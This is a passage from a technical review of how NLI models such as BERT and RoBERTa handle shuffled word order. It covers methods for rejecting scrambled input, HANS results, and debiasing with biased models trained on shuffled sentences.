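Accuracy on normal MNLI and SNLI pairs did not fall, and the effect on shuffled pairs carried over to ANLI, which was not in the training data.

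A third is about as low as the scores in the last column can sensibly go, though Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because none is close to 0. If a model's answers to shuffled pairs contain no information about the gold label, and it uses k different labels across the 100 shuffles of a pair, the gold label is among them with probability k/3. This probability is lowest, at 1/3, when the model gives every shuffle of the pair the same label. To score 0, a model would have to avoid the gold label every time, which is only possible if its answers contain information about that label.

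A model that answered "neutral" to every shuffled pair would therefore score about a third, and RoBERTa probably does something similar. If its probabilities are 33.4%, 33.3% and 33.3%, and the same label is always slightly ahead, it will always output that label. A model that chose a label at random each time would be no better at identifying the correct answer, but it would score nearly 100%.

The drop to 32.8% shows that RoBERTa stopped using the clues in the words of shuffled pairs. Its accuracy over all shuffles can't exceed the share of pairs with an accepted shuffle, so that accuracy fell from about two thirds to a third or less. The drop doesn't show that the model became unsure, because confidently answering "neutral" would give the same score. Sinha and colleagues don't report the entropy after training, but the loss directly rewards giving the labels equal odds, so low confidence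 is the more likely explanation.

### Confidence thresholds and an "invalid" label

An unsure model still outputs a label, so a program that uses it needs a rule for when to ignore the answer. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting bad input, using RoBERTa-base:

- **Threshold:** reject any input for which the most likely label has a probability below some cutoff. This needs no retraining.
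- **Entropy training with a threshold:** fine-tune the model further with a loss like the one above, then apply a cutoff. Their printed formula also adds the entropy where it should subtract it.
- **"Invalid" label:** add a fourth label to the task and train the model to give it to corrupted input.

They chose the cutoffs and weights using a tenth of the training data. The corrupted test inputs came from all nine of their transformations, including ones that delete or replace words, so the detection rates cover all of these changes, not just shuffling.

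| Method | MNLI accuracy | Corrupted MNLI inputs rejected | SNLI accuracy | Corrupted SNLI inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | – | 90.9% | – |
| Threshold | 83.4% | 58.0% | 88.0% | 54.7% |
| Entropy training with a threshold | 86.1% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| "Invalid" label | 85.4% | 97.1% | 90.9% | 98.4% |

The threshold alone works badly because RoBERTa is nearly as confident on corrupted input as on normal text, so a threshold that rejects many corrupted pairs also rejects normal ones. The threshold doesn't change RoBERTa's labels, so the drop in MNLI accuracy from 87.3% to 83.4% suggests that it rejected about 4% of all normal pairs even though RoBERTa had labeled them correctly.

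Gupta and colleagues tested three standard calibration methods, and none fixed this problem. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. All three methods reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on normal MNLI pairs, but on sorted, reversed, shuffled and copied text, the share of unchanged answers stayed between 80% and 82%, the same as before. One of the methods, temperature scaling, could not have lowered this share, because it rescales the probabilities without changing which label comes first. The others adjust confidence using normal text, which doesn't teach a model how to handle scrambled sentences.

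Gupta and colleagues consider the "invalid" label the best compromise. That is clearly true on SNLI, where it did not reduce accuracy. On MNLI it reduced accuracy by nearly two points, compared with just over one for entropy training, so the choice there depends on how often bad input occurs. They also report that a model trained to reject one kind of corruption could often reject others, which matters because nobody can list in advance every way text might be garbled.

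### Preliminary training on swapped words

Pham and colleagues took a less direct approach. They had found that models fine-tuned on CoLA, the grammaticality task, reject nearly all shuffled sentences, so they gave RoBERTa a similar task before the real one:

1. Take sentences from the training data of the target task, such as RTE.
2. Make a fake version of each by swapping two random words.
3. Fine-tune RoBERTa to tell real sentences from fake ones.
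4. Replace the small added classifier with a new one and fine-tune the model on the target task.

RoBERTa learned to spot about 95% of the shuffled pairs in held-out data. After the second round of fine-tuning, its sensitivity to shuffling on the target tasks nearly doubled, as measured by a score s that equals 1 when shuffling reduces accuracy to chance.

| Task | Correct answers kept after shuffling | Sensitivity s | Accuracy on normal text |
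|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, ordinary training | 80.8% | 0.38 | 72.2% |
| RTE, with preliminary training | 64.0% | 0.72 | 73.2% |
| QNLI, ordinary training | 91.1% | 0.18 | 92.6% |
| QNLI, with preliminary training | 82.4% | 0.35 | 92.7% |

These models have no "invalid" label, but "not entailment" can serve as one. If every changed answer on RTE went from "entailment" to "not entailment", the share of shuffled entailed pairs that the model still labeled "entailment" fell from about 62% to 28%. This is a large improvement but far from the near-complete rejection that Gupta and colleagues achieved.

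Pham and colleagues also conclude that greater sensitivity to word order improves performance on normal text, but their evidence is weak. The average gain is one point on RTE, or about three of the 277 test pairs, and 0.14 points on QNLI. Even if the gains are real, they could have come from extra training on sentences from the task rather than from greater sensitivity to word order.

In a variant of this approach, Al-Negheimish and colleagues trained BERT to separate normal Wikipedia sentences from shuffled ones, then used it in a system for DROP, a test of numerical questions about a passage. The system still gave shuffled questions the same answers as the originals. They conclude that models need an explicit way to flag bad input. The two results could also differ because of the task, or because this training used Wikipedia instead of the task's own sentences.

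### Forced Invalidation

Al-Negheimish and colleagues' main method, Forced Invalidation, resembles Gupta and colleagues' "invalid" label but uses only n-gram shuffling. It has two steps:

1. Shuffle training examples in blocks of one, two or three words, in equal proportions, and label them "invalid". Mix them one to one with normal examples.
2. Add "invalid" to the model's possible answers and fine-tune it as usual.

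Models have reason to reject shuffled input because it often has no single right answer. A poster about the method by Al-Negheimish and colleagues shows the shuffled question "red more, balls cubes Which do or we shiny have blue and?" The original could have compared red balls with shiny and blue cubes, or red cubes with shiny and blue balls, and the answers might differ. Al-Negheimish's doctoral thesis, *Towards numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension*, therefore describes the aim as flagging examples that a model can't answer reliably. For MNLI this is stricter than the data requires, since the words alone are enough to label about 80% of the pairs. Rejection makes sense where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

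The table shows how often BERT-base answered "invalid". The researchers trained one model on RTE and used a model trained on MNLI for all the other rows. They shuffled either the premise or the hypothesis, but not both.

| Test set | Premise shuffled, blocks of 1 / 2 / 3 | Hypothesis shuffled, blocks of 1 / 2 / 3 | Normal pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 99.2 / 97.6 / 94.5% | 99.5 / 97.4 / 94.8% | 1.4% |
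| MNLI mismatched | 99.5 / 98.2 / 96.2% | 99.5 / 97.4 / 94.5% | 1.3% |
| RTE | 99.6 / 98.2 / 94.6% | 98.6 / 96.7 / 96.0% | 0.4% |
| ANLI round 1 | 100 / 100 / 99.8% | 99.7 / 98.1 / 95.2% | 0.7% |
| ANLI round 2 | 100 / 100 / 99.9% | 99.1 / 98.5 / 93.9% | 0.5% |
| ANLI round 3 | 100 / 99.9 / 99.8% | 98.7 / 97.3 / 94.8% | 1.3% |

Shuffling is harder to detect with longer blocks because the text breaks in fewer places. A typical ANLI premise has about 54 words, so it splits into 18 three-word blocks with 17 joins, and shuffling breaks nearly all of them. A typical MNLI premise has 16 words and only five joins, and a nine-word hypothesis has two. The larger number of joins probably explains why the model does better on ANLI premises than on the MNLI premises it was trained on.

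Some of the missed shuffles are not really mistakes. Splitting "On Sunday morning the old dog slept very late" into three-word blocks and reordering them can give "the old dog slept very late On Sunday morning". Apart from the capital letters, this is a normal sentence with the same meaning, but Forced Invalidation labels it "invalid" in both training and testing. The method also keeps the final punctuation in place but lets the capitalized first word move, so a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals could detect many shuffles from the misplaced capital, without using grammar.

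A false-alarm rate of about 1% matters when garbled input is rare. Suppose one pair in 1,000 is shuffled. Out of 100,000 pairs, the model would catch about 99 of the 100 shuffled ones and, at the MNLI rate of 1.36%, also reject about 1,360 normal ones. More than nine in ten rejections would be false alarms. The one-to-one training mix makes this worse because it trains the model as if half of its input were invalid. Requiring a higher probability before rejecting a pair would reduce the false alarms, but the model would miss more shuffled pairs.

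The researchers also report that the method works on Arabic inference pairs. It was less successful on SWAG, where a model has to choose the most likely of four continuations of a sentence. They added "is invalid" as an extra choice during training and removed that choice for testing. Shuffling the continuations lowered accuracy to near chance, as intended, but shuffling the sentence before them made little difference. A model can choose correctly 60% of the time without that sentence, so it may never have learned to rely much on it.

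### Results on HANS

Rejecting shuffled text would be more valuable if it also made a model better at using word order in normal text. HANS can be used to test this because its hypotheses reuse the premise's words in grammatical sentences. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 0.58% to 38.14% for subsequence pairs and from 2.66% to 11.48% for constituent pairs. Accuracy on entailed pairs of both kinds stayed above 99%.

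BERT's results on HANS vary widely between training runs, and these baselines are low. The table adds averages from Min and colleagues, who also used BERT-base.

| Training | Non-entailed subsequence pairs | Non-entailed constituent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, baseline for Forced Invalidation | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary, average of 100 runs | 5% | 13% |
| 1,215 shuffled pairs with random labels added | 6% | 14% |
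| 1,215 pairs with subject and object swapped added | 23% | 18% |
| Forced Invalidation | 38.1% | 11.5% |

The gain on constituent pairs disappears in this comparison, since 11.5% is slightly below the average for ordinary BERT. The gain on subsequence pairs looks more solid. The accuracy of 38.1% is well above ordinary BERT's average and also above the result for swapped subjects and objects, but below the 50% expected from guessing.

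The model could have made even this gain without understanding the sentences. Three of the five types of non-entailed subsequence pairs have premises that are easy to misread, such as "The senators paid in the office danced" and "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived." A model trained to detect scrambled text might well answer "invalid" to these. If the scoring counts every answer other than "entailment" as non-entailment, as is usual on HANS, those answers would be marked correct. The entailed premises are mostly simpler, as in "The author read the book", which would explain why accuracy on them hardly changed. The rate of "invalid" answers on HANS would settle the question, but Al-Negheimish and colleagues don't report it.

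On the lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy improved when the premise did not entail the hypothesis but fell when it did. The researchers call the fall surprising and suggest that the model had stopped using the shortcut. This is plausible, because a model that stops counting shared words has to compare the sentences properly to get entailed pairs right. Min and colleagues saw the same thing after training on swapped pairs without an "invalid" label. Accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on entailed overlap pairs and from 100% to 67% on entailed passives. Some of the fall under Forced Invalidation could also come from rejecting odd but grammatical premises like "The tourists by the actor called the authors."

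### Detecting a shuffle and understanding a sentence

The main objection to these methods is that detecting scrambled text is a different skill from using word order to work out what a sentence means. For example, a system could put a separate model that only detects scrambled text in front of an ordinary BERT trained on MNLI. With a good detector, the system would reject nearly all shuffled pairs. But the detector would let grammatical sentences through, and BERT would still predict that "The doctor called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the doctor", so the system might do no better on HANS than BERT alone.

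In Forced Invalidation, one network learns both to classify normal text and to reject scrambled text, so what it learns about scrambled text could help with normal text. The results suggest that it helps little, if at all. Entropy training didn't reliably improve accuracy on ANLI either. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on the first round of ANLI and fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points on the other two.

Results on CoLA also suggest that models learn to recognize signs of shuffling in particular. About 30% of the sentences in CoLA are unacceptable English. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues applied Forced Invalidation to this task, BERT labeled only 2.3% of the normal test sentences "invalid", compared with 92% to 98% of the shuffled ones. It could distinguish shuffled sentences from those with ordinary grammatical errors. This is useful for filtering out shuffled input, but it has little to do with understanding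 who did what to whom in a sentence.

Min and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs stayed between 19% and 35% when they added shuffled pairs with random labels, but reached 73% when they added pairs with swapped subjects and objects. This is a limited test of shuffling, because Forced Invalidation uses hundreds of times as many shuffled pairs and gives them a consistent label. Still, swapped pairs, unlike shuffled pairs, can teach a model that two well-formed sentences with the same words can have different meanings.

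The two kinds of training pair don't conflict, so a model could learn from both, labeling scrambled sentences "invalid" and giving swapped ones an ordinary label. Shuffled pairs can also help if they keep their gold labels, because a model trained on them has to rely on whatever shortcuts survive the shuffling. Researchers can then use this biased model to steer another model away from those shortcuts.

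## Using shuffled sentences to find shortcuts in the training data

If shuffling removed all the meaning from a pair, a model trained on shuffled pairs could predict the gold labels only from shortcuts. Puli and colleagues (2024) use such a model to find training pairs solvable with a shortcut. They then train another model on normal sentences, giving those pairs less influence. This method doesn't require a list of shortcuts in advance.

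This method is limited because shuffling removes only part of the meaning. "Dogs" and "animals" are related in any order, so a model trained on shuffled text learns both shortcuts and things that a good model should know.

### Semantic features and nuisances

A semantic feature relates to the label in the same way in every dataset for a task, while a nuisance feature's relation to the label varies between datasets. In recognizing cows in photos, the shape of the head is a semantic feature and the grass in the background is a nuisance. In NLI, who did what to whom is semantic. The link between "nobody" and contradiction in SNLI is largely a nuisance, since it reflects how people wrote the dataset's sentences.

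Let y be the label, x the input, x* its semantic features and z its nuisances. Puli and colleagues assume that every dataset D for a task follows

p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, x*)

Only the middle factor depends on the dataset. Writers in one project may use "nobody" mostly in contradictions, while those in another may use it evenly across labels, but a given meaning leads to the same label in both.

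A biased model predicts the label from z. The difficulty is to build one without knowing what z is.

### Why labeled data are not enough

Puli and colleagues prove that some extra knowledge is necessary. For any learning algorithm trained on labeled data from one dataset, there is a task on which the algorithm scores no better than 50% on some other dataset, even though a fixed rule is 90% accurate on every dataset.

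The proof uses inputs with two parts, x₁ and x₂. Both parts and the label are each either +1 or −1. In task A, x₁ is the semantic feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every dataset, while x₂ is the nuisance feature and may agree with the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. In task B, the two parts swap roles.

1. Take training data in which the nuisance also happens to agree with the label 90% of the time. The data then look exactly the same in both tasks, so even unlimited data would not show which task it is.
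2. There are four possible inputs and two possible answers to each, which makes 16 possible rules. Only "answer x₁" beats 50% in every dataset of task A.
3. In task B, x₁ is the nuisance. In a dataset where it never agrees with the label, "answer x₁" scores 0%.

The table shows how some of the 16 rules do on task A.

| Rule | Nuisance never agrees with the label | Nuisance always agrees |
|---|---|---|
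| Answer x₁ | 90% | 90% |
| Answer x₂ | 0% | 100% |
| Answer the opposite of x₂ | 100% | 0% |
| Answer +1 if either part is +1 | 45% | 95% |

The algorithm fails on at least one of the two tasks, whatever rule it selects. This is a worst-case result, and real data are rarely perfectly ambiguous; MNLI, for example, contains a few pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. But the theorem explains why collecting more data of the same kind may not help. He, Zha and Wang (2019) had already made the same point without a proof in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*.

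One form of the extra knowledge is a set of training datasets in which the nuisance has different strengths. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a classifier had to tell rappers from nurses by their biographies. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training set and 80% of the other, and the test set reversed the pattern. The classifier scored 53% with ordinary training and 87% with invariant risk minimization, which looks for a predictor that works equally well in all the training sets.

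A language model can also supply the knowledge needed to find shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, the model proposes surface patterns as yes-or-no tests on the text, and the researchers then check which patterns change a classifier's answer when removed. Puli and colleagues instead use the knowledge that meaning depends on word order. They scramble the order and check what still predicts the label.

### Semantic corruption

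Let T(x, δ) be a corrupted version of the input x, where δ stands for the random choices involved, such as the order drawn for a shuffle. T is a semantic corruption if, in every dataset of the task,

T(x, δ) ⊥ x* | z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Someone who already knows the nuisances learns nothing more about the semantic features from the corrupted input. The condition "given z" is necessary because nuisances are also clues to the meaning. For example, a reader who finds "nobody" in a shuffled SNLI hypothesis can guess that the original hypothesis contradicted its premise.

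Since the input is related to the label only through x* and z, it follows that

p(y | T(x, δ), z) = p(y | z)

A model trained on the corrupted input therefore can't predict the label any better than the nuisances allow.

Replacing every word with a random one also satisfies the definition, but it destroys the nuisances too. A useful corruption must keep all the information the nuisances carry about the label (in symbols, y ⊥ z | T(x, δ)).

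Puli and colleagues give an example with numbers in which both conditions hold exactly. The label y is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The nuisance z comes from a normal distribution with mean D × y and standard deviation 1, where D differs between datasets. The input contains z three times, with a minus sign in position y:

- y = 1: x = (−z, z, z)
- y = 2: x = (z, −z, z)
- y = 3: x = (z, z, −z)

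The position of the odd one out always gives the label, so that position is the semantic feature. The three numbers always add up to z, wherever the minus sign is.

Suppose that D = 2 and the input is (4, −4, 4). The odd one out is in second place, so the label is 2. Shuffling produces (−4, 4, 4), (4, −4, 4) or (4, 4, −4) with equal probability, as it would if the label were 1 or 3, so the position of the minus sign no longer indicates the label. The sum is still 4, however, and z averages 2, 4 and 6 for labels 1, 2 and 3. Given the shuffled numbers, label 2 therefore has a probability of 79%, and the other two have 11% each. If D were 0, the sum would not help predict the label, and each label would have a probability of one third. A model trained on the shuffled numbers therefore learns only the nuisance, because shuffling removes the information in the position of the minus sign.

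Lexical overlap is like the sum, since shuffling the words doesn't change it. Who did what to whom is like the position of the minus sign, at least in sentences like the one about Jon and Bob. The comparison is imperfect because a sentence's original order can often be inferred from its words, and a biased model that restored that order would be using the sentence's meaning.

### How accurate the biased model has to be

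If the nuisances were known, a researcher could cancel their link to the label by giving each training example the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

Suppose the three labels are equally common overall, but 80% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments, 10% are neutral and 10% are contradictions. Among these pairs, each entailment gets a weight of (1/3) / 0.8 = 0.42, and each neutral or contradictory pair gets (1/3) / 0.1 = 3.33. Each label then makes up one third of the weighted total, so complete overlap no longer predicts the label. Under the assumptions above, ideal training on the reweighted data produces the best model among those that perform equally well on every dataset.

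Without knowing z, the researcher can use the shuffled-text model's p(y | T(x, δ)) in the weights instead. Puli and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let p_⊥ be the data reweighted with the true nuisance model and p_T the data reweighted with the shuffled-text model. Then

‖p_⊥ − p_T‖₁ ≤ m ε

The left side adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions. On the right, ε is the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the label, and m limits how large the weights can get:

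ε² = E[(p(y | T(x, δ)) − p(y | z))²]

m² ≥ E[1 / p(y | T(x, δ))²]

Both averages are over p_⊥ and the random shuffles. If ε is 0.05 and m is 4, the distance is at most 0.2, and any classifier's accuracy differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two versions of the data. If shuffling removes all the meaning and keeps everything useful about the nuisances, ε is 0 and the two versions are identical.

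The proposition gives no practical guarantee for NLI. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can measure ε without labels for the nuisances. Also, the bound applies to reweighting, which Puli and colleagues use for images, while for NLI they use three other training methods with a similar aim but different formulas.

### Product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train a biased model and a main model together. To build their biased model for HANS, they wrote features by hand, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Puli and colleagues replace this model with one that reads shuffled pairs. For each training pair:

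1. The biased model reads the shuffled version and gives each label k a probability b_k.
2. The main model reads the normal version and gives each label a probability m_k.
3. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each label and divides by the total:

   c_k = b_k m_k / Σ_j b_j m_j

4. The loss is −ln c for the gold label, and training adjusts the main model to reduce it.

The biased model learns from its own separate loss. After training, the researchers discard it, and the main model labels normal pairs by itself.

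If the biased model gives the gold label a probability of 1, the combined answer is already right and the main model learns nothing from the pair. If the biased model gives all three labels equal probability, it doesn't affect the combined answer, and the main model trains on the pair as usual.

The division in step 3 is essential. Without it, the biased model's term would have no effect on the main model, which would get ordinary training. The appendix of Puli and colleagues' paper omits the division and gives the quantity to maximize as ln b + ln m for the gold label. Puli and colleagues follow Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' training procedure, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

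There is a good reason to multiply the probabilities. He and colleagues, who developed nearly the same method, assume that the nuisances and the semantic features are independent once the label is known. If the labels are also equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x*, z) ∝ p(y | x*) · p(y | z)

The biased model supplies p(y | z), so the main model does best by learning p(y | x*), the prediction from the semantic features alone.

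### Debiased focal loss and Just Train Twice

Debiased focal loss, also from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, uses the biased model only to decide how much each pair counts:

L = −(1 − b)^γ ln m

Here b and m are the probabilities that the biased and main models give to the gold label, and γ is usually 2. A pair adds little to the loss if the biased model gives its gold label a high probability. The original paper leaves out the minus sign, so minimizing its formula would train the main model to give the gold label a low probability. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) gives the correct formula.

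Just Train Twice is simpler. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly on the normal data, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a new model in which those examples count λ times. If E is the set of errors and ℓ the ordinary loss, the new model minimizes

λ Σ ℓ (examples in E) + Σ ℓ (all other examples)

Puli and colleagues change only the first stage. They train the first model on shuffled pairs, so E contains the pairs that it can't classify correctly from shuffled text. For MNLI they set λ to 6.

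To compare the methods, suppose two training pairs have complete overlap, but one is an entailment and the other is neutral. For both pairs, the biased model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the main model currently gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, which gives 0.48, 0.03 and 0.01, then divides by the sum, 0.52, to get combined probabilities of 92%, 6% and 2%.

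The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the main model's score for the gold label. In ordinary training, this strength is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that label.

| Method | Push on the entailed pair | Push on the neutral pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| Product of experts | 0.08 | 0.94 | 12 |
| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 35 |
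| Just Train Twice (λ = 6) | 0.40 | 4.20 | 10.5 |

All three methods shift the training toward the pair on which overlap gives the wrong answer. Just Train Twice uses only whether the biased model was right, so a correct prediction with 35% probability counts the same as one with 99%. The other two methods use the biased model's probabilities and can distinguish these cases.

All three also give extra influence to pairs with wrong gold labels, because a biased model usually gets those wrong too.

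The original Just Train Twice assumes that a briefly trained model makes its mistakes because of shortcuts. Liu and colleagues checked this on MNLI, where the shortcut was a negation word in the hypothesis. The model did worst on neutral pairs with a negation, which make up about 1% of the training data. The first stage selected 67% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of its selection. These figures imply that it selected about 30% of the training data, mostly pairs that were hard for other reasons. Using shuffled text should make the selection more relevant, because it will include more of the pairs that need word order.

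### Choosing the block length

Shorter blocks leave less of the meaning intact but also break up multi-word nuisances. The table shows how often a phrase stays inside one block, assuming it is equally likely to start anywhere in a block.

| Block length | Single word ("nobody") | Two words ("nobody is") | Three words ("the lawyer danced") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | never | never |
| 2 | always | 1/2 | never |
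| 3 | always | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | always | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Shuffling leaves phrases that carry meaning intact as often as shortcuts of the same length. With blocks of three words, "nobody is" and "not guilty" both stay intact two thirds of the time. So no block length keeps the shortcuts while removing the meaning.

Long blocks also work poorly for short hypotheses. Shuffling in blocks of four never changes a hypothesis of four words or fewer, and it often leaves slightly longer ones unchanged.

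Making the blocks too short seems safer than making them too long. If they were so short that shuffling destroyed all the useful information, the biased model would do no better than chance, and product of experts would become ordinary training. With blocks so long that shuffling changed nothing, the biased model would be an ordinary NLI model, and the main model would learn little from any pair an ordinary model can solve.

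Puli and colleagues tried blocks of one to four words and chose the length by testing the trained models. For product of experts and debiased focal loss, they tested on 1,000 examples from the HANS training set and chose n = 3. For Just Train Twice, they used validation pairs grouped by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and chose n = 1. This fits the table, since two of the HANS heuristics depend on runs of words and negation is usually a single word. But results differ only slightly between block lengths, so the choices may be partly due to chance.

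The selection also weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the nuisances, because choosing n uses that knowledge even though training doesn't. Liu and colleagues found this kind of selection critical for the original Just Train Twice. On a bird photo task, accuracy on the hardest group was 86.7% when they tuned the method for that group and 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

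When the blocks are single words, the approach is close to two older ones. He et al. had already used a bag-of-words model as one of their biased models. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, trained a bag-of-words model alongside a recurrent network and removed the part of the network's representation of each sentence pair that overlapped with the bag-of-words representation. Puli et al. add longer blocks, the theory, and a version for images that shuffles square patches.

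### Masking the premise

Another way to corrupt an NLI pair is to delete the premise and train the biased model on the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis alone can't determine whether it follows from the premise, so any success the model has should come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with two coin flips, where the label is whether the coins differ. The input has two numbers of the same size z, and each coin sets the sign of one number. The size is a nuisance related to the label. Deleting one number is again a perfect semantic corruption, because the remaining number still shows z, but its sign gives the result of only one coin, which isn't enough to tell whether the two differ.

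Premise masking and shuffling keep different information:

| Information | Premise masked | Both sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Single words in the hypothesis, such as "nobody" | kept | kept |
| Phrases in the hypothesis | kept | depends on block length |
| Lexical overlap | removed | kept |
| Hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | removed | depends on block length |
| Related words, such as "dogs" and "animals" | removed | kept |

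A hypothesis-only biased model can't measure word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, so it can't steer the main model away from relying on that overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that training with such a model did not improve accuracy on HANS. Shuffling keeps the overlap, so it covers more shortcuts.

The drawback of shuffling, shown in the last row, is that it preserves related words, which are often a valid reason for the label. Masking the premise has less of this problem, though Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues think that even the cues in a hypothesis can include information that the task requires. For example, a vague hypothesis such as "Someone is somewhere" is almost certain to be true whatever the premise.

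### Single words carry meaning

In an example from SNLI, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals, and fields are outdoors. Both facts hold in every dataset, so they are semantic by Puli and colleagues' definition, and a model can still use them after any shuffle. Shuffling therefore fails the strict test for a semantic corruption in NLI. Puli and colleagues concede that individual words keep their meaning after shuffling.

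Shuffled sentences probably keep much of their meaning. On MNLI, a hypothesis-only BERT from He and colleagues scored 52.5%, and their bag-of-words model scored 66.1%. They note that a bag of words still narrows down the possible meanings, so not all of this success is due to shortcuts. RoBERTa reached 80% on shuffled MNLI pairs after training on such pairs. Neither the bag-of-words model nor RoBERTa had the original word order, so much of the 14-point difference may come from RoBERTa's better knowledge of what words mean. Puli and colleagues' biased model is a fine-tuned BERT, which also has much of this knowledge.

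Statistics alone can't separate the meaningful words from the others. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) discusses the review "the pizza was amazing", where both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. A model trained on shuffled reviews would use both words, so a method that treats everything the model learned as a nuisance would discount "amazing" along with "pizza".

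The effect of this mistake is easy to calculate for product of experts, which multiplies the biased model's probabilities, b, by the main model's, m. The combined probabilities fit best when b × m is proportional to the correct probabilities, so the main model learns the correct probabilities divided by b. Suppose the correct probabilities given the whole sentence are 90% for entailment and 5% for each of the other two labels.

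| Biased model's probability of entailment | What the main model learns for entailment |
|---|---|
| 33% | 90% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 95% | 19% |

If the biased model used a nuisance feature, dividing its evidence out is correct. If it used the fact that dogs are animals, the main model loses valid evidence. In the last row, the main model would even give the wrong answer once the biased model is removed.

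Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why many supposed nuisances are hard to classify. Joshi and He also worked on the shuffling method. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if an example with the feature and the label lost the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither.

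Two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis have low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore them. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, since deleting it often changes the label, but a low probability of sufficiency. The same is true of word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing "actor" in the hypothesis to "teacher" removes both the full overlap and the entailment. A good model must use features like "not" and overlap together with others.

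Their experiments support the distinction. Removing information about overlap from RoBERTa-large's internal representations sharply reduced its accuracy on the task, while removing information about exclamation marks had little effect. The model also correctly classified 94% of the non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MNLI, compared with 56% of those in HANS. It evidently doesn't treat overlap as sufficient for entailment in ordinary text, and some of its mistakes on HANS may come from unfamiliar constructions.

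These results count against erasing what a bag-of-words model can detect, which is close to what Zhou and Bansal do. They are a weaker objection to product of experts and debiased focal loss, which change how much each pair counts but leave the features in place. After training with either method, Joshi and colleagues could read the degree of overlap from the model's representations about as easily as before. The main model also keeps much of what it learned about words in pretraining, so it may still encode the fact that dogs are animals, even if it gives this fact too little weight.

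Puli and colleagues measured how much meaning shuffling leaves in images. They made a set of bird photos in which the background was unrelated to the type of bird, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from the bird itself. Accuracy was 86% on whole images, 73% with shuffled patches 56 pixels wide, and 58% with shuffled patches 14 pixels wide. They did not report a similar test for NLI, which would require pairs in which neither overlap nor the writers' favorite words predict the label. A biased model trained on shuffled versions of those pairs could beat chance only by using meaning, so its accuracy would measure how much meaning remains at each block length.

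## Whether biased models built from shuffled text make classifiers more robust

A biased model trained on shuffled sentences raises BERT's accuracy on HANS by three to five points, about as much as one built around the HANS heuristics. This is the main NLI result of Puli and colleagues, and the gain is probably real. But ordinary BERT's score varies by at least as much between studies, researchers have reported larger gains with other methods, and one test suggests that the biased model also makes BERT rely less on valid evidence.

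### Accuracy on HANS

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for three epochs with product of experts or debiased focal loss, using four random seeds per setting. They tested the models on all 30,000 HANS pairs. The table compares biased models whose input is shuffled sentences, the hypothesis alone, or hand-written features meant to capture the HANS heuristics ("known shortcuts"). The scores for known shortcuts come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across runs.

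| Input to the biased model | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcuts | 66.3 ± 0.6% | 69.3 ± 0.2% |
| Shuffled, blocks of 1 word | 65.7 ± 2.0% | 66.5 ± 1.5% |
| Shuffled, blocks of 2 words | 66.0 ± 0.9% | 68.5 ± 0.7% |
| Shuffled, blocks of 3 words (selected) | 66.7 ± 1.5% | 68.4 ± 1.5% |
| Shuffled, blocks of 4 words | 66.2 ± 2.9% | 65.0 ± 2.0% |
| Premise masked | 64.5 ± 1.9% | 65.2 ± 0.7% |

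Ordinary training scored 63.6 ± 1.1%. Puli and colleagues report that debiased focal loss with shuffled text closes 84% of the gap between ordinary training and known shortcuts:

(68.4 − 63.6) / (69.3 − 63.6) = 4.8 / 5.7 ≈ 84%

The same calculation gives 115% for product of experts, because shuffled text did slightly better than the known shortcuts. These percentages are imprecise. With four runs, the standard error of the 68.4% is about 0.75 points, and shifting it by that much would change the 84% to 71% or 97%. The gains over ordinary training are more certain, at about three standard errors for product of experts and five for focal loss.

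Premise masking closes only about 30% of the gap with either method, as expected of a biased model that can't detect word overlap.

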